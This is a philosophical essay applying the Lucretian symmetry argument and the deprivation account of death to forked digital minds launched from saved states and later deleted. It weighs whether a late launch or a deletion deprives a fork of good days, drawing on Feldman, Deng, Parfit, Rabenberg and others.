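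The share of a fork's life since launch is a poor guide to whether Kaufman's reply applies, because even a fork that has spent its whole life running separately can have a biography that could have started earlier. The reply applies to the extent that the biography depends on events that had not happened by the earlier launch date. If B spent its ten days answering people's questions about that week's news, a fork launched on day 100 could not have had those experiences until day 130. If B spent them on a self-contained exercise, the operator could have given it the same ten days from day 100.

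## Would an earlier launch have given the fork more life?

Even if the operator could have launched B itself on day 100, B might not have run for longer. It would have started thirty days sooner, but it might also have ended thirty days sooner.

The deprivation account's formula for the harm of a death can be extended to any event:

loss from an event = lifetime value in the nearest world without it − lifetime value in the actual world

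The nearest world without an event is how things would have gone if the event had not happened. A negative result means the event was a benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visit to the dentist, which hurts but prevents months of toothache, so the patient's life goes better overall. For forks, let each day of running count as one unit and each day in storage as zero. This assumes B's days are good, and equally good. If they were miserable, every gain below would be a loss.

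It also matters which event we remove. Without the launch on day 130, B might never have run separately. According to the encyclopedia, birth is the mirror image of death, but it starts a good thing whereas death stops one. B's launch likewise started a good thing. The operator's decision on day 100 to leave the file in storage, however, may have deprived B of something. Even if we remove that decision, the nearest possible world might be one in which the operator waited 29 days instead of 30. So suppose the operator was ready to launch B on day 100 and held back only because a colleague objected. Without the objection, B would have started on day 100, and the remaining question is when it would have ended.

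### Longer, or only earlier?

In *An asymmetry*, Belshaw presents Lucretius' argument as assuming that a life could be longer by starting earlier as well as by ending later. But Hilda gained five years from an earlier birth only because we supposed she would still have died on the same day.

People don't usually imagine an earlier birth like that. Feldman pointed out, as Watson reports, that when we imagine an earlier birth, we keep the lifespan fixed and move the death back too. When we imagine a later death, we leave the birth where it was. In Feldman's example, a woman called Claudette misses 35 years of a possible 85, through either an early death or a late birth. Watson objects that the two sets of years might not be equally good, since an earlier birth would have put Claudette in the world of 1915 to 1950. This objection is weaker in B's case, because days 100 to 130 were probably much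 like days 140 to 170.

Jeremy Simon replies to Lucretius that dying later would guarantee us more life, whereas being born earlier might only move our lives earlier, according to *Objections to Jeremy Simon's Response to Lucretius's Symmetry Argument* (Witonsky and Whitman, 2018). Simon thinks this explains why it is reasonable to wish for a later death but not for an earlier birth.

There is a good reason to treat a later death differently from an earlier birth. Hilda had lived for 25 years when she died on 1 December 2008. When we imagine that she survived that day, we keep those years as they were and add to them. But if she had been born five years earlier, nearly everything about her life could have been different, including how and when it ended.

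Yet the deprivation account depends on what would have happened, not on what is guaranteed. Even a later death guarantees only some more life, perhaps very little, since someone whom firefighters rescue from a burning house might die in a car crash the next morning. If Hilda died of an inherited disease that kills people at 25, an earlier birth would have given her no more life. If she died in a flood that drowned everybody in her town, it would probably have given her five more years. Simon is right that an earlier birth often fails to lengthen a human life, but that doesn't show that it never would.

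A follower of Lucretius can also ask specifically about an earlier start that makes the life longer. Simon's own reconstruction of Lucretius, reproduced in Gillett's *Nature's Distorted Mirror* (2018), starts from the premise that nobody regrets that their life "does not extend back farther than it actually does". On a natural reading, such a life would start earlier but end at the same time. Few people seem to regret missing those earlier years, even when told that the years would have made their lives longer. If so, the difference Simon identifies can't fully explain their indifference.

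Witonsky and Whitman argue instead that people who don't wish for an earlier birth are concerned about losing the unique content that is important in their lives, not about how much life they would have. This is an objection to Simon's account of people's wishes, and it leaves open whether an earlier start would make a life longer.

Neither explanation fits B very well. An operator can schedule B's shutdown for a fixed date, in which case an earlier launch would give B more life. B also wouldn't have lost any content it had at launch, since all its memories came from the file. D would have lost its memories of the thirty days that aren't in the file.

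### The days in four cases

The table compares the actual lives of B and D with three alternatives, assuming for the sake of argument that a copy made on day 100 could have been D. Gains and losses are in brackets. On the new-individual view, a fork's life includes only the days since launch, while on the multiple-occupancy view it also includes the days shared with A.

| | B, new individual | B, multiple occupancy | D, new individual | D, multiple occupancy |
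|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual: starts day 130, deleted day 140 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 140 |
| Starts day 100, still deleted day 140 | 40 (+30) | 140 (+30) | 40 (+30) | 140 (0) |
| Starts day 100, still runs 10 days | 10 (0) | 110 (0) | 10 (0) | 110 (−30) |
| Starts day 130, deleted day 170 | 40 (+30) | 140 (+30) | 40 (+30) | 170 (+30) |

If the deletion date is fixed, an earlier launch gives B thirty more days on either view. If B is a new individual, its life is longer, and if it has existed since day 0, its life no longer has a gap. D gains thirty days only if it is a new individual. On the multiple-occupancy view, D was already running on those days because A's days were also D's. Copying earlier would only have made D diverge from A sooner.

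With the run fixed at ten days, the earlier separation shortens D's life by thirty days. D would have separated from A on day 100 and ended on day 110, so on this reckoning D benefited from the later copying. This loss is strange because A runs on either way, the copy runs for ten days either way, and the machines do the same amount of work. The only difference is whether thirty days of A's life also count as D's. Someone who accepts the multiple-occupancy view can accept this result, but it is a reason to be careful about adding up the lifetimes of individuals who overlap.

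Gillett would reject the comparison between a longer and a shorter run. He imagines a simulation that runs an exact copy of your mind for five months and then ends for good. Once it has ended, he argues, it makes no difference to the copy whether it ran for five months or five years, because permanent nonexistence wipes out the value of its experiences. He uses the case to explain why death is fearful and doesn't ask when the copy could have started. If he is right, deletion on day 170 is no better for B than deletion on day 140. His argument might give B a reason to want never to end, but it gives B no reason to want to end later, and a later end is a large part of what most people want when they fear death. On the deprivation account, a good day is good for B when B lives it, and deletion afterwards doesn't undo that.

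### What would have ended an earlier run?

The row of the table that applies depends on why B ended on day 140. Suppose the operator's lease on the machines expired that day and the operator had to delete everything on them. As with Hilda in the flood, the end date did not depend on when B launched, so an earlier launch would have given B thirty more days.

If a customer had instead paid for ten days of computing, B would have used them up by day 110, and the earlier launch would have added nothing. The two limits can also combine. Let *L* be the launch day, *S* the day on which the machines shut down and *K* the number of days that the customer has paid for. Then:

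days of running = the smaller of *K* and *S* − *L*

If the customer paid for 25 days and the machines shut down on day 140, B ran for only 10 days because it started on day 130. If it had started on day 100, it would have run for all 25 days, 15 more than it did. Any start up to day 115 would have given B the full 25 days, and starting before then would only have made those days come sooner.

Some forks end when they finish a task. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that creates Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Emma can divide a problem into parts and give each part to a copy that runs just long enough to solve it and report back. For such a copy, an earlier start usually means an earlier finish. But if B's task was to watch a set of instruments until day 140, B would have run longer with an earlier launch. And if the task would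 have taken 25 days on day 100, because A had not yet done the groundwork, launching then would have given B fifteen more days.

Emma's story suggests another possible limit. Her hardware doesn't age, but her performance drops sharply after more than a hundred years of subjective time without a reset. Running her in decline is expensive, so the company often returns her to an earlier state. Suppose A's operator similarly deletes any copy that has 140 days of history, including the days it inherited. D reached that limit on day 140. If the operator had created D on day 100, D would have had forty days left instead of ten. It would have gained thirty days on the new-individual view and none on the multiple-occupancy view, as with a fixed deletion date. B would have gained nothing from an earlier launch, because a file doesn't age in storage and B would have had forty days to run whenever it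 was launched.

So under the same policy, a late start could harm live forks but not stored ones. The operator may also have followed no rule and simply felt like deleting B on day 140. We might then be unable to say what would have happened to a fork launched on day 100, and the formula would give no definite loss. This difficulty is common in human cases too, but operators often leave better evidence. If the operator had already scheduled the shutdown before day 100, for instance, it is reasonable to keep the shutdown date fixed.

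C started on the same day as B and is still running, so we don't yet know whether the wait shortened its run. It will have lost thirty days if it ends on a date that doesn't depend on its launch, but none if it ends after a set amount of running time.

### Thirty days against an open future

With the deletion date fixed, an earlier launch could have given B at most thirty more days, because the operator saved the file on day 100. Nothing in the example limits how much time B could have gained from later deletion. Deletion on day 170 would have given it thirty more days, and deletion on day 1140 would have given it a thousand. On the multiple-occupancy view, D could not have gained any time from an earlier copy, while on the new-individual view, its gain depends on how much earlier a copy of A could have been made and still been D.

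The cap applies to B's file, but not to every stored-state fork. Suppose an operator leaves a file untouched for five hundred years, launches a fork from it, and loses the machine in a fire ten days later. An earlier launch might have given the fork five more centuries of running. The fire may have deprived it of much less time, if the operator had planned to delete it the following week. The cap also depends on speed. If B ran at ten times the original speed, the thirty days from day 100 could have held three hundred days of experience, though each day after deletion would also have held ten times as much.

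Bradley and Saad suggest that, on the deprivation account, Emma's death would plausibly be much worse for her than a typical human death is for a human, provided that nobody otherwise mistreated her. If running on a computer lets her live indefinitely, or enjoy more than humans can, death deprives her of much more. They add the proviso because the company's best defence of destroying copies of Emma may be that it otherwise treats them so badly that their lives are worse than no life.

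If more life would always be good, Nagel suggests, then every life may end badly, however long it lasts. Bernard Williams thought that more life would eventually stop being good. In "The Makropulos Case", he argued that we have reason to live because we have categorical desires, which don't depend on our being alive anyway. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life has such a desire, while someone who wants food only if they have to go on living does not. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would lose these desires and be left with nothing but boredom, and that if they acquired new ones, it would hardly be clear that they were still the same person. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that many people would welcome gradual changes in what they care about. Even if Williams is right, B had run for only ten days and remembered only 110, so deletion could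 have deprived it of a great deal of good life before boredom set in.

A distant future may also count for less than a near one. McMahan measures the misfortune of a death by how much good the victim would have had and how strongly the victim, at the time of death, is related to the later self who would have enjoyed it. Suppose, for illustration, that this relation weakens by half every century. An endless life of equally good years would then count for as much as about 144 undiscounted years, since 100 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 144. The loss could not exceed that, but the limit is still more than 1,700 times thirty days. The days that B might have had from day 100 would hardly be discounted, because they would have come straight after the memories in the file.

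The formula depends on how long B would have run, and these large numbers only describe how long it could have run. If the operator had spared B on day 140, it might have deleted B a week later, in which case the deletion on day 140 deprived B of only seven days. A life of a thousand years would require somebody to keep paying for the machines. Nagel considered limiting how remote a possibility can be before missing it stops being a misfortune, since otherwise it would be a misfortune not to be a genius. Draper suggests that missing highly improbable goods is harmless. On that view, B's thousand years might not count. The earlier launch was a less remote possibility, since an operator could have launched the file on day 100 with a single command.

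But probability can't fully explain which losses matter. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You were very likely to get the money, yet the stroke arguably didn't harm you. A long life is also still desirable even if it is unusual. Nagel made this point about human mortality, and it seems to apply equally to forks when an operator deletes every one after ten days.

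Even a real and enormous loss need not call for enormous grief. In *Your death might be the worst thing ever to happen to you*, Timmerman (2016) denies that we should lament a death exactly as much as it is bad for us. He thinks we should have two attitudes to our deaths, one of which depends on when we can reasonably expect to die. If B knew from the start that the operator would delete it on day 140, it could not reasonably have expected to live a thousand years.

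The late launch and the destruction of B can also deprive it of the same amount of running time. Suppose that a fire destroys B's machine and every copy of its state on day 140, and that the operator would otherwise have deleted B on day 170. B would have run for thirty more days without the fire. It would also have run for thirty more days if it had launched on day 100 instead of day 130 and the fire had still destroyed it on day 140.

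## If a late launch is also a loss, how should a fork regard it?

Suppose B lost the thirty days from day 100 to day 130 because it was launched late, and the thirty days after day 140 because it was deleted. If all those days would have been good, the two losses are equal on the deprivation account.

B could follow Lucretius and mind neither its late launch nor its deletion. It could mind both, as Feldman recommends. Or it could mind deletion more, for a reason that doesn't depend on whether the same fork could have started sooner. The philosophers who developed these answers were thinking of human lives, so applying them to B goes beyond what they wrote.

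### Minding neither loss, or both

Lucretius' answer is consistent, and it would spare B some distress. But if B has no reason to mind losing the days after day 140, it has no reason to prefer deletion on day 170, and the operator has no reason to postpone the deletion for B's sake. This is hard to accept if we grant that those days would have been good for B.

Feldman agrees with Lucretius that it is irrational to feel differently about equal losses, but he would correct this by minding late birth more rather than death less. Kaufman, like Cyr, finds this harder to believe than the Epicurean conclusion. It seems easier to believe about B, because its loss has a definite size and cause, and people do resent delays like that. A prisoner kept in jail for an extra month by a clerk's mistake can still regret the month years later.

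A fork can mind both losses without being miserable about both. Deng (2015), in *How A-theoretic Deprivationists Should Respond to Lucretius*, reports that philosophers who accept both losses usually distinguish what merits distress from what we should feel distressed about, all things considered. World poverty, for example, merits a great deal of distress, but nobody can be miserable all the time. Deng is not quite satisfied with this response, because poverty seems bad in a way that a late birth doesn't.

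According to Johansson, we have that impression because we usually have reason to try to prevent what is bad for us. Nobody can try to prevent their own late birth, so we wrongly conclude that it isn't bad. Deng replies that we can still regret bad things we can't prevent. If it is bad for us that God doesn't exist, for instance, we have some reason to regret it, but it isn't clear that we have any such reason to regret a late birth. B couldn't have prevented its late launch either, but the operator could have, so B could at least complain to the operator.

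### The hospital and the pleasure drug

The third answer usually relies on future bias. Parfit illustrated it with a patient who wakes in hospital, unable to remember the previous day. The patient needs an operation that surgeons can't perform under anaesthetic, and afterwards they give a drug that removes the memory of it. The nurse knows that the patient either had ten hours of agony yesterday or will have one hour later today, but has to check which. Parfit would hope for the ten hours yesterday. Even without the amnesia, he would rather have had five hours of pain yesterday and be finished than have had two hours yesterday with one more still to come.

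Death is bad because of the good experiences it prevents, not because it hurts. Harman explains in *Fischer and Lamenting Nonexistence* that Brueckner and Fischer therefore wanted a case about pleasure. In their example, a drug gives an hour of intense pleasure, followed by amnesia. You wake in hospital and learn that you either took it yesterday or will take it tomorrow, and they think you would clearly prefer tomorrow. The two hours are equally pleasant, so this preference might only break a tie. Rabenberg describes a more demanding version, in which the patient hopes to have one pleasant hour later today rather than to have had two hours of much more intense pleasure yesterday.

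Brueckner and Fischer conclude that death deprives us of something we care about, while a late birth deprives us only of past pleasures, to which we are indifferent. They allow that we could have been born earlier.

Future bias depends on someone's position in time, so it should apply to a fork as it does to anyone else. On day 135, the days B missed by starting late are behind it and the days it will miss through deletion are ahead, whether B began on day 0 or day 130. The fork's origin matters only in setting up the test. If the pleasant hour happened on day 110, after the operator had saved the file, it was A's, not B's. B's preference for an hour tomorrow might then be an ordinary preference for its own pleasure over somebody else's.

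A fork might not have the bias at all. Deng cites experiments by Caruso and colleagues (2008) as evidence that people favour the future even when researchers remove factors such as the unpleasantness of anticipation, but those experiments tested humans. Parfit imagined a man called Timeless, who is as gloomy about ten hours of pain yesterday as about ten hours today, and argued that such a man is conceivable. If B were like Timeless, it would mind its two losses equally without trying. Parfit thought we would be happier that way, because people near the end of life could enjoy looking back as much as others enjoy looking forward.

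### Can a bias justify an attitude?

Kaufman objects that future bias only explains why we mind death more than late birth. Lucretius could accept the explanation and reply that the bias is the problem. Kaufman adds in a note that a bias is by definition an irrational preference, but we could call it a preference for the future instead and still ask whether it is reasonable. His main objection holds whichever term we use. He wants an objective difference between the time before birth and the time after death, but the one he offers, biography, is little help with B.

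Fischer has argued that caring especially about the future is rational because it helps us survive. But a useful attitude can still be mistaken. An animal that treats every rustle as a predator may live longer than its neighbours even though it is nearly always wrong. Parfit considered a similar defence, that we care less about the past because we can't affect it, and replied that we are just as biased when we can't affect the future. A prisoner who knows that torture is unavoidable is still greatly relieved when it is over. Likewise, B may mind deletion on day 140 more than the late launch, even if it can't do anything about the deletion.

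Parfit also noticed that the bias is much weaker when we think about people we love. He imagined an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of pain, and then learns that the months have already passed and she is dead. The exile would hardly be relieved. Similarly, a friend of B's might be as sorry about the late launch as about the deletion. If so, future bias reflects B's own point of view and is very weak evidence about which event was worse for B.

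Deng tries to provide the objective difference that Kaufman asks for. The "A-theoretic" in her title has nothing to do with the mind A. A-theorists are philosophers who think that the present is special in reality itself, perhaps because only the present exists, or because events really move from the future into the present and then into the past. If the passage of time is such a deep change, Deng suggests, it could also change what experiences are worth. A pleasure would lose its value for a person as it became past. How good or bad an event is for someone now would then depend only on the present and future:

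current value of an event = good still to come with the event − good still to come without it

Her example is a traveller who worries about dying on a flight. If the traveller has 100 units of good still to come with the crash and 1,000 without it, the death has a value of −900. An earlier birth would only have added pleasures that are now past, so the late birth is not now bad for the traveller at all.

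Applied to B, with one unit for each day of running, the formula gives these losses:

| Day on which we assess the loss | Loss from the late launch | Loss from deletion on day 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 115 | 15 | 30 |
| 130 | 0 | 30 |
| 135 | 0 | 30 |
| 155 | 0 | 15 |
| 170 | 0 | 0 |

While B is running, only deletion is bad for it, which is the result Deng wants. But on day 100 the coming delay is just as bad for B as the deletion. Deng accepts that late birth can be bad for people before they are born, though she notes that someone could avoid this by adding that nothing is bad for anyone who has not yet existed. With that addition, a human's late birth is never bad for them, and neither is B's late launch on the new-individual view. On the multiple-occupancy view, B has existed since day 0, so the addition makes no difference, and on day 100 B has as much reason to mind the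 coming thirty days in storage as to mind deletion.

Critics say pleasures don't become worthless when they end. Deng replies that a past pleasure *was* valuable, and that this is enough to make sense of being glad about it. Another objection is that two people whose lives have been equally good so far seem equally well off today, even if one of them has only misery ahead. Deng agrees that the present moment has the same value for both, but thinks the world as a whole is now worth less to the one with the miserable future.

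Deng also mentions a weaker version, in which past experiences lose only part of their value. If they kept half of it, B would still lose 15 units from the late launch on day 135, compared with 30 from deletion. This seems more believable than past experiences losing all their value, but it makes late launches bad again. Both versions depend on a disputed theory of time, and Deng allows that it may be better to accept that late launches and deletion are both losses.

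### Earlier starts and better futures

Even people with a strong future bias may care about the past. Tisi (2023), in *Against Brueckner and Fisher's solution to the Lucretian Symmetry Argument*, observes that someone who prefers chocolate cake to apple pie may still prefer apple pie to nothing. Likewise, B might prefer thirty extra days in the future to thirty in the past, and still prefer the past days to none. Harman similarly objects that future bias could at most explain why people wish *more strongly* for a later death than for an earlier birth, whereas Brueckner and Fischer wanted to explain why people don't wish for an earlier birth at all.

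Brueckner and Fischer replied that past pleasures matter to us when they lead to future ones, such as pleasant memories. Yi (2016) raises a different objection in *The Symmetry Argument Against the Deprivation Account*. He imagines that he is about to learn Japanese. He won't enjoy the lessons, but he will enjoy using the language afterwards. If he had been born earlier, he could have finished the lessons by now and would have more pleasure ahead of him. So even someone who cares only about the future can have a reason to regret a late birth.

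B could have the same reason if it needs six dull days, worth nothing in themselves, to learn a new method of analysis and enjoys every day after that. A launch on day 130 then leaves it only four enjoyable days before its deletion. If the operator had launched it on day 100, it would have learned the method by day 106 and had ten enjoyable days ahead on day 130. The late launch therefore deprives B of six good days that would have come after day 130. D might lose nothing in this way, because it already knew the method at launch if A learned it on day 110.

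Brueckner and Fischer answer that they meant to compare lives with equally good futures. Their drug case includes amnesia so that the past pleasure has no later effects. Yi objects that the deprivation account is about what *would* have happened, and people born earlier would usually have learned things and made friends that improved their later lives. An observer can partly check this for B, because A ran from the saved state through those same thirty days, and its record shows what a mind like B could learn in them.

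Tisi argues that a late birth can be worse than an early death. His example is Charles, a medieval prince born in 1300, whose elder brother was born in 1298. Charles longs to be king, but his brother inherits the throne when their father dies in 1320. Charles dies of an injury at 50, and would otherwise have lived three more years. Had he been born in 1297, he would have inherited the throne and reigned for most of his life. Tisi thinks missing this reign was a greater loss to Charles than missing three years at the end of his life.

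The example works if we count what lay in Charles's future when he was born. But by the time he is dying, the years when he might have reigned are over, and a strictly future-biased Charles would mind only the three years to come. B's complaint about the six days fades in the same way. All six are ahead on day 130 and in the past by day 136, although B has recovered none of them. If a bias towards the future can justify anything, it can justify a change in B's feelings as time passes, but the lifetime totals stay the same.

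### Hopes, wishes and fears

Rabenberg distinguishes hopes from wishes. A hope concerns what is actually the case, for all we know, whereas a wish may be for something we know is false. He thinks most people hope for a long future but don't hope that they have already existed for longer than they believe. He explains this difference by pointing out that we know roughly how old we are. If our lives had started decades earlier than we think, we would be badly mistaken about ourselves, and we have good reason to hope that we aren't. A surprisingly long future wouldn't involve any such mistake, so his explanation doesn't rely on future bias.

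This explanation may apply in reverse to B. When B starts running, it seems to remember a hundred days. If nobody has told it that it is a fork, it may assume that it is A and has existed all that time. On the new-individual view, it has existed for only a moment. It would be disturbing for B to discover that its past is *shorter* than it believed, so B has reason to hope for the longer past.

B may also hope that its launch was early. Until it checks a clock, it can't tell whether it is day 100 or day 130. If it knows the machines will shut down on day 140, it should hope for day 100, which would leave it forty days instead of ten. Rabenberg describes a patient with total amnesia who hopes to be 40 with forty years left rather than 50 with thirty left. He thinks such uncertainty about one's past is very unusual in humans, but any stored-state fork might start out with it. In B's first moments,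 then, future bias is a reason to care about the launch date, even though it was supposed to make a late beginning matter less.

Once B has read the clock, it can only wish that the operator had launched it sooner. Rabenberg thinks people have a good reason to wish for a later death and not an earlier birth, because, as Feldman noted, we usually picture only the later death as lengthening life. But if we compare being born earlier and dying on the same date with being born on the same date and dying later, and both lives are equally long, he doubts that either wish is more reasonable.

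Rabenberg considers the reply that a later death would leave more life ahead of us. If B runs for forty days, then on day 135 it has 5 days left if it was launched on day 100, 35 if on day 130, and 38 if on day 133. By that reasoning, if B was launched on day 130, it should wish it had been launched and deleted three days later, though this would give it no more life. Rabenberg finds the corresponding result for humans absurd. He suspects that it makes sense to *hope* to be someone with more life ahead, but not to *wish* for a different life on that ground.

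Rabenberg suggests that we may wish for a later death more often than an earlier birth simply because it is easier to imagine. B can imagine an earlier start just as easily, by picturing itself starting on day 100 with the memories it already has.

Fear is different from both hope and wishing. On day 135 B can fear its deletion, but it can't fear a launch that has already happened. Harman notes Nagel's point that we mind death partly because, as it approaches, we have little left to look forward to. An earlier launch wouldn't have changed that for B, because on day 139 it would still have had one day left. So B can reasonably dread deletion and only regret the late launch, much as Nagel thought regret at hatching late would feel different from the fear of death. This doesn't mean that the late launch was a smaller loss for B.

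### How easily could it have been different?

B might have no reason for regret if an earlier launch was only a remote possibility. Timmerman argued that the Milky Way could have formed earlier, and that someone could therefore be deprived of the time this would have given them. Kaufman replies by appealing to Nagel's limit on how remote such possibilities can be. He says that dying in a car crash tomorrow is clearly a misfortune, but that it is hard to see the age of the galaxy as one.

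That is reasonable for galaxies. An earlier launch of B, however, required only that the operator's colleague not object. This is much more like the car crash, which might not have happened if the driver had left home a minute later. Kaufman could tighten the limit to exclude a launch that the operator had already prepared, but that would also exclude many of the ways people could have avoided fatal accidents, and he could then no longer count death as a misfortune either.

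His reply is stronger for D if A spent its time following world events. For D to start sooner with the same memories, those events would also have had to happen sooner, which is again something like moving the galaxy.

### What a fork sees in the mirror

Humans remember nothing from before their birth, the period Lucretius treats as a mirror of the time after death, but B seems to remember a hundred days of work and conversation from before its launch. Its only gaps are the thirty days just before launch and the time before day 0. D has no recent gap.

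On the new-individual view, B didn't exist on any of the days it remembers. Whether that time was nothing to B depends on which of the two arguments Warren distinguishes we mean. In the passage about Carthage, as Tisi quotes it, Lucretius writes that "we felt no pain" in the time before us. If A was in pain on day 50, B felt none, and acquiring the memory on day 130 doesn't change that. But the modern argument starts from the claim that we are untroubled by the time before we existed. B may well be troubled by day 50, because it may remember the pain or feel ashamed of something A said.

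This weakens the modern argument's starting point, though perhaps not by much. Being troubled by what happened at a time is different from minding that we missed it. Someone can be horrified by a war that ended before they were born without wishing they had been there. B also remembers different days from the ones it lost, so a painful memory of day 50 is no reason to think that missing day 115 was bad.

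The remembered days also don't correspond well to the time after deletion. For the two periods to match, an instance running after day 140 would have to remember B's ten days, as B remembers A's first hundred, and neither A nor C does. If the operator had copied B just before deleting it and let the copy run, the periods would have been much more alike, but on Parfit's view B would then have kept most of what matters in survival.

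The thirty blank days mirror deletion better, because they also follow a stretch of life and contain no experience. A Lucretian could tell B that it has already been through a month of what it fears and found nothing grim in it. This may reassure B that deletion won't hurt, but on the deprivation account, deletion can be bad without hurting. A patient who wakes from a month-long coma may likewise find nothing grim in it and still be sorry to have lost the month.

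B can think about its missing month much as the patient does. It can picture day 101 as the day after day 100, with the same plans and the same people to talk to, whereas hardly anyone can picture the year 1850 as a missing part of their own life. This difficulty may partly explain why people don't mind having been born late. If so, forks might mind a late launch, and a Lucretian would have to show that they were wrong to mind, rather than starting from the fact that nobody does.

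A defender of the new-individual view might answer that B has only just begun to exist, so it is confused when it feels as if it has lost a month from the middle of its life. But B would have the same memories whether the operator had resumed an old life or started a new one, so B couldn't tell from its feeling of loss which had happened.
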